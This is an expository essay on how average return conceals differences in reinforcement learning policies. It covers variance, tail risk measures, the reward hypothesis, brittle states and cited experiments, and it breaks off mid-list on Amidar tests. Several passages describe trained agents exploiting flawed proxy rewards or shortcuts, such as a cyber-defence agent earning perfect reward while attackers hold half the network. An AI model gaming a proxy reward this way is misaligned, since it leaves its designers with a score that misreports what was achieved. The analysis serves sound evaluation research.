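# What average return hides about how a reinforcement learning policy behaves

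## What return measures and what averaging leaves out

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. The program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Researchers train game players, robot controllers and language models this way, and they usually judge the resulting policy by its average return. To calculate this, they run the policy many times, add up the reward within each run, and take the mean of the totals.

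Policies with the same average return can behave very differently. *Beyond Expected Return* (Flageat, Lim and Cully, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot that cooks breakfast. One policy makes a superb meal on 85% of mornings and burns all the eggs on the rest, about once a week. Another makes a slightly plainer meal every day. Their average returns are equal, but most people would choose the plainer breakfast. According to *Moments Matter* (Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer, 2026), agents in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy, often reach the same return with quite different behaviour. In simulated walking robots, a small change in the network's parameters can be enough to produce an unstable gait.

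### Basic terms

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ that assigns a number to taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy for one episode produces a trajectory, or rollout: the sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return of that trajectory is

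$$G=\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. (With $\gamma=1$ the return is a plain sum.) The expected return $J(\pi)$ is the mean of $G$ over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Exact calculation is out of reach for most robots and games, so evaluators estimate $J$ by the average return over a finite number of episodes. Flageat and colleagues put the usual number at around 200.

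Real test beds fit this model only roughly. In the Atari video games, a standard benchmark for more than a decade, the agent receives a few recent screen images rather than the true state of the game (Castro, 2025, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*).

The last term is the occupancy measure, the share of its discounted time that a policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$:

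$$d(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

*The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) uses this form, in which the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. Suppose the episode ends with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. Then $d(s,a)$ is the chance that the policy's last step was to take action $a$ in state $s$.

### Three places where information drops out

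The number in a results table is usually the product of three rounds of adding or averaging. The first adds up the rewards within an episode. A return of 10 may come from ten steps worth 1 each, or from nine steps worth 0 and one worth 10. If the reward function gives both the same reward, a car that kept its distance from the wall and one that cleared it by a centimetre will have the same return. Flageat and colleagues give the example of a kitchen robot that fetches the ingredients by a different route each morning. It may earn the same return every time and still be a hazard to the person working beside it.

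The sum also depends on how each reward is weighted. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. Most agents train on a discounted sum, but papers on the Atari games report the undiscounted score, so, as Castro notes, the published figure differs from the quantity that training maximised. Atari researchers also commonly clip each reward to between −1 and 1 during training, so an event worth 1 point and an event worth 1,000 give the agent the same reward.

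Averaging over episodes hides how much returns vary between them. In an invented example, policy A returns 8 in every episode, while policy B returns 10 in 90% of episodes and −10 in the other 10%. Both have a mean return of 8 ($0.9\times10+0.1\times(-10)=8$ for B), but the standard deviation is zero for A and 6 for B. An evaluator who ran policy B 200 times would see about twenty failures, but reporting only the mean would hide them. Statistics that look at the worst episodes separately exist for this reason. If B instead failed once in a thousand episodes, 200 runs would contain no failure about 82% of the time, and no summary of those runs could then reveal it.

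Averaging loses no information about return when the policy, the environment and the starting state are all deterministic, because every episode then has the same return. Otherwise, infinitely many return distributions share any given mean. Flageat and colleagues measured how much the spread varies in practice by running trained policies 256 times each. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with random noise added to its actions, the typical distance of a rollout from the policy's median return was about 119 points for SAC, a widely used learning algorithm, and under 1 point for evolution strategies, a method that searches by randomly perturbing the policy's parameters. SAC also had the higher mean, roughly 6,750 against 4,350, so its spread was small relative to its mean. On a second simulated robot, HalfCheetah, the spreads were much closer, at about 210 for SAC and 182 for evolution strategies.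 The size of the problem evidently depends on the task and can't be inferred from the mean. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, had already argued from experiments on Atari agents that researchers should report a trained agent's performance as a distribution instead of a single number.

The last round of averaging pools scores over training runs and tasks. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined this practice on Atari games, where researchers rescale scores so that random play earns 0 and an average human earns 1. In their case study on 26 games, each training run's score was already an average over 100 episodes before pooling. On a larger set of 55 games, two algorithms scored above 50 on one game, *James Bond*. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds about 0.9 to the mean, nearly as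 much as human-level play on all the other 54 would. The median is insensitive to extreme scores, so an algorithm can score zero on almost half the games without lowering it.

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the runs and averages the rest. This is sensible for comparing algorithms on a handful of runs, but it is a poor way to find flaws because it discards the bottom quarter, where one would look first. They also proposed plotting the whole distribution of run scores, which includes the worst runs, but policy B would still appear as an 8 because each run's score is a mean over episodes.

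Castro later compared two well-known Atari algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, on different subsets of games and found that their ranking could change dramatically with the subset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the choice of metric, data or tuning budget can change which algorithm looks best.

An average score across training runs may not describe any of the policies they produced. For example, if two runs end with policies that score 0 and 16, the average is 8. In *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019) therefore measured variation separately within a training run, between runs, and between rollouts of one finished policy. On continuous control tasks and 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable.

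Jabs and colleagues measured another spread, the variation in a policy's return after one more training update. They updated the same trained policy with different small batches of data and recorded the return of each slightly altered policy. On Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker, the standard deviation of those returns was about 799 for PPO, a standard training algorithm, and 196 for a variant that penalises heavy tails in the predicted returns. Their final evaluation returns were comparable. The variant doesn't always reduce the spread, since on HalfCheetah it raised the standard deviation from 265 to 413. Still, the Walker2D result means that policies with similar scores can differ in whether a single update could make them collapse.

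### Expected return as a weighted sum

The occupancy measure makes it possible to say exactly how much $J$ leaves open. Start from the definition of expected return and write each expected reward as a sum over state-action pairs:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{s,a}P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$$

The reward does not depend on the time step, so it can come outside the sum over $t$. What remains inside is $d(s,a)$ without its factor of $1-\gamma$, and therefore

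$$J(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

Expected return $J$ is the sum of the occupancies $d$, weighted by reward. It is linear in $d$, so shifting a little time from one state-action pair to another changes $J$ in proportion to the difference in their rewards.

In an environment with 100 states and 4 actions, the occupancy measure has 400 entries. The time a policy spends in each state must match the time that the starting distribution and the transitions bring to it, which gives 100 equations and leaves 300 free dimensions. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives the general formula, $|S|(|A|-1)$, or here $100\times(4-1)$. Counting the policy's free action probabilities gives the same number, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so three of them are free. Knowing $J$ adds one more linear equation, which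 leaves 299 dimensions along which the policy's behaviour could change without affecting its score.

The count of 299 dimensions assumes that every state is reachable and that the reward does not give all policies the same score. Variation along many of these dimensions is harmless, such as passing a pillar on the left instead of the right. The possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope (a many-dimensional solid with flat faces). The slice of it with a given $J$ gets smaller as $J$ approaches its maximum, where it may be a single point. For a policy that scores well but below the maximum, the slice still has 299 dimensions, but how far it extends in each depends on the environment.

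Even when a policy maximizes $J$, changing which actions it would choose in a state it never visits has no effect on $J$, because $d(s,a)=0$ for every action there. States that the policy rarely visits have little effect. With $\gamma=0.99$, if a state takes up one ten-thousandth of the policy's discounted time, a difference of 1 in the reward earned there changes $J$ by 0.01.

Occupancy is itself an average, so it can hide the spread of returns for policies like B. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, so that $1/(1-\gamma)=10$, and a policy spends 90% of its discounted time on pairs worth 1 and 10% on pairs worth −1. Then $J=10\times(0.9-0.1)=8$. In one environment, a random draw at the start might set the reward to 1 or −1 for the whole episode. The returns are then 10 and −10, exactly as for policy B. In another, an independent draw might set the reward at each step, and the returns would cluster around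 8 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The occupancies are identical because $d$ gives the frequency of each pair but not which pairs occur together in the same episode. Finding the spread of returns from $d$ also requires the transition rule.

The remaining dimensions can be thought of as behaviour measures, which *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines as functions that take a policy and give back a number. $J$ is one such function among many. The paper's example is a music recommender that works well except that it answers 10% of all queries with the same song, *The Final Countdown*. No single recommendation looks wrong, so only a measure of how often the song comes up would expose the fault. In the paper's worked examples, the tester evaluates the policy on a fixed set of observations, so the measure can cover states that the policy seldom reaches. A distance between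 policies is a similar function that takes two policies instead of one.

Even policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions can rely on different features of the input, as Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) found in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Ensembles of such policies coped better with changed conditions than the individual policies did, which suggests that these internal differences matter once conditions change.

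### A wrong reward and a hidden flaw

People often confuse two complaints about high-scoring policies. The first is that the reward function measures the wrong thing. Karwowski and colleagues treat the reward as a proxy for a true objective and study Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small artificial environments, paired a true reward with a series of imperfect proxies, and optimised each proxy increasingly strongly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell. Once it began to fall, a higher $J$ on the proxy meant a worse policy, and measuring that $J$ more carefully would not have helped.

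The other complaint applies even when the reward is correct. Each of Policy B's bad episodes earns −10, so the reward function does register them, but taking the mean hides them. A rough test is to check the return of an episode that went badly. A high return suggests that the reward is wrong, while a low one suggests that the reward is right and the failure was lost in the averaging.

The test does not settle every case. Rachum and colleagues cite warehouse robots that "play chicken", approaching each other at high speed and swerving at the last moment. Suppose the reward penalises only collisions. The reward has left something out if late swerving is bad in itself, for example because it frightens staff. But if late swerving is bad only because it sometimes causes a crash, the reward may be correct, and a run of lucky episodes hides the risk.

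Policy B's flaw is a small share of disastrous episodes among good ones. A brittle region is a set of states from which success is possible but the policy fails. A near miss is a trajectory that earns a normal return but comes within a small margin of failure. Degenerate convergence, which is not a standard term, is when training settles on a high-scoring policy that doesn't do the task in the general way intended, for instance because it uses a shortcut or a memorised sequence, or that keeps only a narrow part of the useful behaviour. It can fall under either of the two complaints, since some shortcuts exploit a mistake in the reward, while a memorised sequence can score well under a correct reward until the environment changes.

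## Whether one number can be enough

Average return is sometimes exactly the right basis for choosing a policy. The case for it has five premises:

1. The reward counts everything that matters about an episode, in the right proportions.
2. The test episodes match deployment. They start in the same states, follow the same dynamics and last as long.
3. The evaluator ran enough episodes for the average to be close to the expected return $J$.
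4. The user is indifferent to risk, and so values a gamble over returns at its mean.
5. The policy stays fixed after the evaluation.

If all five hold, the policy with the higher average return is the better one to deploy. When the reward counts everything that matters to the user, an episode's return is its value to the user, and if the user is indifferent to risk, the policy's value is $J$. Matching conditions and a fixed policy keep $J$ the same in deployment as in the test, and a large sample puts the measured average close to it.

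A system that picks ads for millions of short web visits comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since no single visit matters much and the operator cares about the total. A single robot that has to work for years in someone's kitchen does not, because its rarest failures may never show up in testing, and its behavior may change if its policy keeps training after the evaluation.

### Whether a reward can express a goal

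The best support for the premise about reward is Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that pursuing any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out when this is true. They described a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They proved that some reward function reproduces the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms.

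Four of the axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's standard theory of rational choice. Completeness requires that every pair of options be ranked, even if they tie. Transitivity rules out cycles of preference. Independence means that someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity means that if an option lies between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is as good as that option. Together, these axioms guarantee a utility function $u$ whose expected value gives the ranking.

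The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, makes it possible to split that utility into rewards for single steps:

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

Here $t\cdot h$ is a history that begins with the step $t$ and continues with $h$. The first step adds the same amount whatever follows, and it multiplies the value of the rest by a discount. Without this axiom, a utility function still exists, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it.

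The theorem also supports the premise about risk. Someone who dreads burnt eggs can give them a very low utility, and the expected utility will reflect that dread. If the reward is the user's utility, the mean already includes the user's attitude to risk.

However, some reasonable goals violate the axioms. Suppose a user wants the highest average return subject to an average of at most 25 units of damage per episode. Policy P averages a return of 5 with 20 units of damage, and policy Q averages 10 with 30, so the user prefers P. Now suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the policy runs or the robot stays switched off, with no return and no damage. The average return and damage become 2.5 and 10 for P, and 5 and 15 for Q. Both are within the limit, so the user now prefers Q. Mixing both policies with the same alternative has reversed the preference, which violates the independence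 axiom. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and acknowledge that constrained goals can fall outside their theorem.

*The Reward Hypothesis is False* rejects the hypothesis because many natural tasks cannot be expressed by a single reward that depends only on the current state and action. It disagrees with Bowling and colleagues less than its title suggests, since these tasks must violate one of their axioms or assumptions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking is equivalent to ranking by a weighted sum of them. A taxi operator who ranks policies by safety, and uses journey time only to break ties, generally cannot reproduce that ranking with a single reward. The completeness axiom, which requires any two outcomes to be comparable, is also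 open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the hypothesis rules out goals whose values are incomparable, and recommends staying open to other ways of describing what an agent should do.

Whether a reward can express a goal depends largely on what "express" means. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) notes that a suitable reward always exists if the goal is just to produce one particular deterministic policy. The designer can give a reward of +1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But an evaluator has to rank imperfect policies against each other, and Skalse and Abate apply this stricter standard.

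Even when the axioms hold, the theorem shows only that a suitable reward exists, and the reward an engineer wrote may be a different one.

### A perfect reward in a compromised network

Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, measured how far a reward can depart from its purpose. In their main simulator, an attacker spreads along a chain of 2 to 50 computers. The defending agent can scan the network, restore a computer or, in the extended version, place a decoy. The researchers trained agents with five reward functions, with 25 training runs per set-up, and tested every agent for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

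They then compared the mean episodic reward with what they call a ground-truth score, the number of compromised nodes at the worst moment of each step (lower is better). The score includes nodes that the attacker seizes and the defender restores within a single step. The usual reward omits these because the simulator calculates it at the end of the step.

One reward function gave −1 for each step in which the attacker held the entire network, and 0 otherwise. With decoys available and the attacker moving first, agents trained on it earned an average of 0.0, the best possible result. The attacker nevertheless held 9.3 nodes on average, in networks whose average size was 17.4. Another reward function gave +1 for every step that ended with no compromised nodes. Agents trained on it also earned a perfect score, 100 out of 100, but with only 0.9 compromised nodes. (That is the best achievable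 figure, since the attacker strikes in 90% of steps and never fails.)

Bates and colleagues report a poor correlation between mean reward and the ground-truth score. This is partly inevitable, because the five reward functions use different scales and a 0 on one need not mean the same as a 0 on another. Some of the figures also seem inconsistent. Agents that lost one point per compromised node averaged about −493 over 100 steps, which implies an average of 4.9 compromised nodes at the end of each step, yet their ground-truth score was 4.1. That score measures a peak, which can't be lower than the final count, so the two averages probably come from different rollouts. Agents that earned a perfect reward of 0.0 still left about half of the network in the attacker's hands. This is more convincing evidence than the correlation because it doesn't depend on comparing scales.

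The ground-truth score is also a single number, and it too can hide differences in behavior. In a second simulator, which models a business network with 13 hosts, agents trained on the +1 reward scored 1.29, against 1.41 for agents trained on the simulator's standard reward. They also kept the attacker out of the more sensitive office machines much better, with 1.3 successful intrusions per episode against 21.8. But the attacker disrupted the main operational server 0.28 times per episode, against 0.03 under the standard reward. Which agent is better depends on how much the server matters, and the ground-truth score doesn't reflect this because it counts every node equally.

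### Episodes that end too early

A test with a good reward can also mislead if it stops too soon. In *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion*, Zhang and Ross (2021) trained a simulated humanoid to run as fast as possible without falling. They compared TRPO, a standard algorithm that maximises discounted return, with a variant that maximises average reward per step. In the usual test, which ends when the humanoid falls or after 1,000 steps, the variant earned 50.1% more reward than TRPO did with its best discount factor. When Zhang and Ross raised the limit to 10,000 steps, the advantage grew to 913%.

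In ten of the longer runs, the TRPO agent lasted a median of 452.5 steps, while the average-reward agent finished all 10,000 steps every time. The usual 1,000-step test was therefore long enough to show that the TRPO agent tended to fall, but it hid the size of the gap between the agents. An agent that never falls earns about ten times as much when the episode is ten times as long, but one that usually falls before step 1,000 gains little from the extra steps. The usual test would be even more misleading for a policy that always fell at step 1,500, because that policy could score the same as one that never fell.

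The discount factor helps explain the falls. At TRPO's best setting of 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.6% of its undiscounted value, so training gave the agent little reason to avoid a fall that far ahead. In its best run, the TRPO agent started faster than the average-reward agent, but its speed was erratic and it fell after nearly 5,000 steps. The mean length of all ten runs was 883 steps, but without that run it would have been 447.

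Test dynamics can also be too easy. Simulators of network defence usually make the attacker and defender take turns in a fixed order, which real attackers have no reason to follow. When Bates and colleagues trained and tested agents with a varying order, the average number of compromised nodes under the +1 reward rose from 0.9 to 6.9. The choice of starting states raises a similar problem, because a test gives no direct evidence about states it never reaches.

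### Measuring risk

A user who is indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer policy A, which always returns 8, to policy B, which returns 10 in 90% of episodes and −10 in the rest. For users who do care about risk, several statistics measure the difference.

The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Policy B's returns lie 2 above the mean or 18 below it, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.9\times 2^2+0.1\times 18^2}=6$.

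The median absolute deviation, or MAD, uses medians instead. To calculate it, the evaluator finds the median return, takes the distance of every return from that median, and then takes the median of those distances:

$$\mathrm{MAD}=\mathrm{median}\big(|G-\mathrm{median}(G)|\big)$$

Policy B has a median return of 10. Its return is 10 in 90% of episodes and 20 away from the median in the other 10%, so the median distance is 0.

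A lower confidence bound, or LCB, combines performance and spread by subtracting a multiple of the spread from the mean. The user chooses the multiple $k$, and a larger $k$ expresses more aversion to risk:

$$\mathrm{LCB}=\text{mean}-k\times\text{spread}$$

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over only the worst episodes. The 10% CVaR is the mean return of the worst tenth, which is −10 for policy B. CVaR depends heavily on the level chosen. At 20%, half of the episodes included are good, and B's CVaR rises to 0. At 100%, CVaR equals the mean return over all episodes.

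Another policy, C, is the mirror image of B and returns 6 in 90% of episodes and 26 in the rest.

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Median return | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| MAD | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LCB from standard deviation, $k=1$ | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| LCB from MAD, any $k$ | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10% CVaR | 8 | −10 | 6 |

The standard deviation separates A from B, but it rises with C's occasional windfalls just as it would with disasters. MAD is the same for all three policies, so an LCB that uses MAD can't separate them either, however large $k$ is. Of these measures, only CVaR distinguishes B from both A and C.

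These results bear directly on the proposal by Flageat and colleagues, who recommend the LCB as a replacement for average return and use MAD as its measure of spread. They chose MAD because it is robust to outliers. Half of all returns lie within one MAD of the median, and it makes no difference how far away the other half are. That is an advantage when an outlier is a measurement accident, but policy B's outliers are the burnt breakfasts. When an evaluator can afford only a few rollouts, Flageat and colleagues suggest replacing the mean in the formula with the median as well. Policy B would then score 10 and beat policy A. (In two places the paper calls MAD the "mean" absolute deviation, though its formula uses medians. A true mean absolute deviation would be 3.6 for policy B.)

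The researchers tested SAC, evolution strategies and TD3, a relative of SAC, on the Ant and HalfCheetah robots, with ten training runs per algorithm. All the policies faced random starting states, and in some conditions the researchers also added noise to the actions, observations, rewards or network parameters. On Ant, evolution strategies had the smallest MAD of the three under every kind of noise, while TD3 was nearly as variable as SAC when the actions were noisy, with a MAD of 108. On HalfCheetah, however, TD3 was steadier than evolution strategies when the actions were noisy, with a MAD of 139 against 182.

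Flageat and colleagues also trained a version of evolution strategies that explicitly rewards consistency. With noisy actions on Ant, it reduced the MAD from 0.87 to 0.55 and raised the mean return by about 10%. Behaviour can therefore become steadier without lowering the return, though SAC's mean was still much higher.

Policy B's pattern seems to appear in the paper's results. On Ant with random starts and no added noise, SAC had a MAD of only 1.7. The appendix recalculates the LCB using standard deviations, and its figures imply a standard deviation of about 773. SAC's mean return was about 170 points below its median, which suggests that the outliers were mostly bad episodes. An otherwise consistent policy that lost about 3,700 points in one episode out of 22 would produce roughly these numbers, and the MAD would not reveal that loss. This is only an illustration, because the published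 figures are averages over training runs.

The choice of spread measure can change which algorithm ranks higher. In the same condition, SAC averaged 7,269 and evolution strategies 5,306. With MAD and $k=2{,}000$, evolution strategies scored higher, 4,627 to 3,646. With the standard deviation and $k=2$, SAC kept its lead, 5,722 to 5,202. Flageat and colleagues are right that users should be able to state how much they care about consistency, but a statistic that includes the worst episodes would be a better way to do it.

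### Tails of trained policies

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) applies CVaR to algorithms designed for safety. These algorithms maximise return while trying to keep an episode's expected cost, incurred for example through contact with hazards, within a set limit. High cost is bad, so the tail here is the tenth of episodes with the highest cost. A policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes and a cost of 100 in each of another 10 has a mean cost of 10 but a 10% CVaR of 100.

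Tetteh and Fleming tested five standard algorithms on tasks in which a simple robot moves among hazards. The cost budget was 25, and each training run was tested on 100 episodes. On one task, the algorithm CPO had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. No combination of algorithm and task kept the average of its worst tenth within the budget. CPO's result on this task is the only clear case of a mean hiding a bad tail, because every other combination had a mean cost of 47 or more, already over the budget. CPO also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

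A policy's average sometimes hides how badly it does in its worst rollouts. *BCPPO* (2026) reports that 18 of 175 trained policies met the budget for mean cost while their CVaR exceeded it. Similarly, in the business network from the cyber-defence results, agents trained on the +1 reward had fewer compromised nodes on average than those trained on the standard reward, but more in the worst 5% of rollouts (3.11 against 2.02). Bates and colleagues recommend the simpler +1 reward partly because it lowers risk, but in this network it raised risk as measured by the worst 5% of rollouts.

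### One long run instead of many

Indifference to risk is easiest to defend when the results of many parallel episodes are added together, and much harder when a single agent carries its gains and losses forward. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, explain the difference with a bet. An agent starts with 100 and stakes all its wealth on a fair coin flip each round. Heads increases its wealth by 50%, and tails reduces it by 40%.

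Each round multiplies wealth by $(1.5+0.6)/2=1.05$ on average, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round. But a long run contains about as many tails as heads, and one of each multiplies wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, or $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.949$ per round, a loss of about 5%. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their mean is 110.25, but three out of four agents have lost money. After 100 rounds, the mean is about 13,150 and the median is about 0.52.

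The mean is correct, but a tiny number of agents with long winning streaks hold almost all of the money. Someone who owns a single agent will almost certainly not own one of these. Baumann and colleagues call such a process non-ergodic, meaning the average over many runs at one moment differs from the average over time within one run.

Even after training with PPO, agents that could choose what fraction of their wealth to stake ended with less than they started with, though they lost less than an agent that always staked everything. Staking a quarter of their wealth each time would maximise the typical rate of growth, at about 0.6% a round. An evaluator could find this strategy by averaging the logarithm of final wealth instead of the wealth itself.

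Baumann and colleagues also describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. A direct route through a crowd takes 10 steps, but each trip carries a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns more per trip on average, about 89 points compared with 80, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed and stop earning anything.

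The problem in this second example is simpler, because it comes from treating one trip as an episode. A destroyed robot makes no more trips, so by the 23rd trip the safe route has the higher expected total. An evaluator who counted 23 or more trips as one episode could choose correctly using the plain average. Longer episodes do not help with the coin bet, where the mean moves further from the typical result with every round.

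### What a better statistic can repair

A defender of single-number evaluation can accept most of this and reply that the mean is the wrong number. If users dislike risk, evaluators should report CVaR, an LCB or the average of some utility function. For example, under an exponential utility, which gives extra weight to low returns, policy B can be worth the same as a guaranteed return of about 5.1, and it would then rank well below policy A.

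Training on such quantities can also produce better policies. *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a planner for spacecraft inspections to maximise mean return minus a penalty on its variance. With a moderate penalty, the probability of a negative return fell from 12.9% to 7.5%, while the expected return fell by about a quarter. Penalising variance worked well there because negative returns came only from failed high-risk inspections. In a task with occasional windfalls like policy C's, the same penalty could discourage the agent from pursuing them. Sometimes the tail can be improved with little loss in the mean. In *RAMAC* (2025), which trained agents from recorded data, changing the CVaR level on one HalfCheetah task shifted the tail while the mean score barely changed.

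In other tasks, even strict constraints on the worst episodes fail to make them safe. Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter kinds of constraint on their hazard-filled navigation task. As the constraints tightened, return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130. On two simulated running tasks, several methods brought the cost of the worst episodes within the limit without making return collapse. They argue that controlling the worst episodes requires safe, high-scoring episodes to be common, and these were rare in the navigation tasks.

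Skalse and Abate proved that changing the reward function generally cannot build risk aversion into the mean return. If the discount factor is at least 0.5 and two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, the returns they assign differ only by a constant and a positive scale factor. Therefore, no reward function can turn the original return into its logarithm, for example.

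In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1. A user who subtracts more than twice the variance from the mean prefers the steady total. To achieve it, the agent has to consider the reward it has already received, but a reward based only on the current state and action gives it no reason to. Adding the earlier reward to the state solves the problem. An evaluator can more simply leave the reward unchanged and apply the utility function to the return of each finished episode.

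So the reply answers the objection about risk, but it doesn't help with flaws that don't show up in the returns. Every statistic in the table is computed from a list of returns from test episodes, so two policies with the same list will get the same value for each statistic. For example, the rewards of the cyber-defence agents that scored 0.0 had almost no bad tail for CVaR to measure, because zero was the maximum. The researchers found the problem only because they counted something else.

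CliffWalking, a classic exercise, shows how this can happen in a task with a sensible reward. An agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, losing one point per step and 100 points if it falls. In *Beyond Expectation* (2026), an agent trained to avoid risk stayed furthest from the cliff, while one trained to seek risk walked right along the edge. The risk-seeking agent's final trajectories were reported to be 15.0 steps long, with no variation. If such an agent never falls during the test, it earns the same return every time, so the standard deviation of its return is zero. Its mean and CVaR are also both higher than those of an agent that takes a longer, safer path.

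A designer who anticipates the danger can add a penalty for walking beside the cliff. Skalse and Abate discuss instructions that concern what could have happened as well as what did, such as a rule against entering any state from which an unsafe one is quickly reachable. They proved that an ordinary reward can replace such an instruction in any one environment, but that no single reward can do so in every environment, except in trivial cases. So someone has to work out which squares are next to the cliff, and do it again if the cliff moves.

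## States from which a high-scoring policy fails

Even a policy with an excellent test record may have brittle regions, where it fails although another policy would succeed.

### What counts as a brittle region

Let $p_\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ succeeds if it takes control in state $s$. (Success needs its own definition in each task, such as staying upright for the next 500 steps.) The brittle region of $\pi$ is then

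$$B_\pi=\{s:\ p_\pi(s)\le 0.5\ \text{ and }\ p_{\pi'}(s)\ge 0.9\ \text{ for some policy }\pi'\}$$

The cut-offs are arbitrary, but the gap between them keeps out states that are hard for every policy.

A state is hopeless if no policy succeeds from it, as when a car is one metre from a wall at 100 km/h. Nobody can try every policy, so testers look for controllable states, from which at least one known policy goes on to succeed. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, treat a state as controllable if it lies on a high-return trajectory with enough steps left for a test. One success is good evidence that a state isn't hopeless, but failures are much weaker evidence that it is, because a better policy may exist.

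In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) define a self-driving policy's feasible set as the states from which it will stay safe indefinitely. A state outside that set is recoverable if some other policy can bring the car safely back into it. Not every brittle state is recoverable. In their example of a motorway with an on-ramp, another policy could stay safe from certain states on the ramp. No policy could return the car from those states to the original policy's feasible set, so a backup driver who took over there could never safely hand back control.

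In a brittle region, the policy fails even though its observation is accurate and the dynamics and reward are the same as in training. For example, a car that sits slightly askew in its lane on a dry road is in a brittle region if a learner driver could straighten it but the policy steers it into a ditch. Two other kinds of failure look similar. With an adversarially altered observation, the car is in an ordinary position but someone has tampered with the camera image. In a changed task, the dynamics or the reward are different, for instance because the road is icy, so the right actions may be different too.

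*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to language models. It counts a failed chain of reasoning as recoverable if another continuation from the same point reaches the correct answer.

### Why ordinary tests miss them

Most reinforcement learning algorithms train a policy largely on trajectories that the policy itself produces. Early in training, a walking robot stumbles constantly and so practices recovering. As it improves, it stumbles less, and its experience narrows to the states it passes through when walking successfully. The evaluator then runs the finished policy from the usual starting states, and the policy passes through the same narrow set. If the policy fails from states outside that set, running more episodes won't reveal it.

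In other areas of machine learning, researchers hold back part of their data for testing. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) explain in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this isn't enough for reinforcement learning, because the held-back data would come from the same trajectories as the rest. A policy could then pass the test by doing well in a very small subset of states, so the test states have to come from outside those trajectories.

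### Editing a game of Amidar

Witty and colleagues divided states into three groups. On-policy states are those the policy reaches from its normal start with more than some small probability. Off-policy states are those it doesn't reach but another policy could. Unreachable states are valid under the rules, but no policy can get to them from the normal start. For example, in a grid where every move goes right, an agent that starts halfway up the left side can never reach the top left corner, though it could still get to the goal if placed there.

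The agents in the test played Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player scores by moving along line segments on a board and dies on touching one of five enemies. The agents were DQNs with refinements that were state of the art in 2018. A DQN estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate.

For off-policy states, the researchers used three methods:

- **Human starts:** Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over at various points between steps 100 and 900.
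- **Agent swaps:** The agent took over partway through a game played by a different trained agent.
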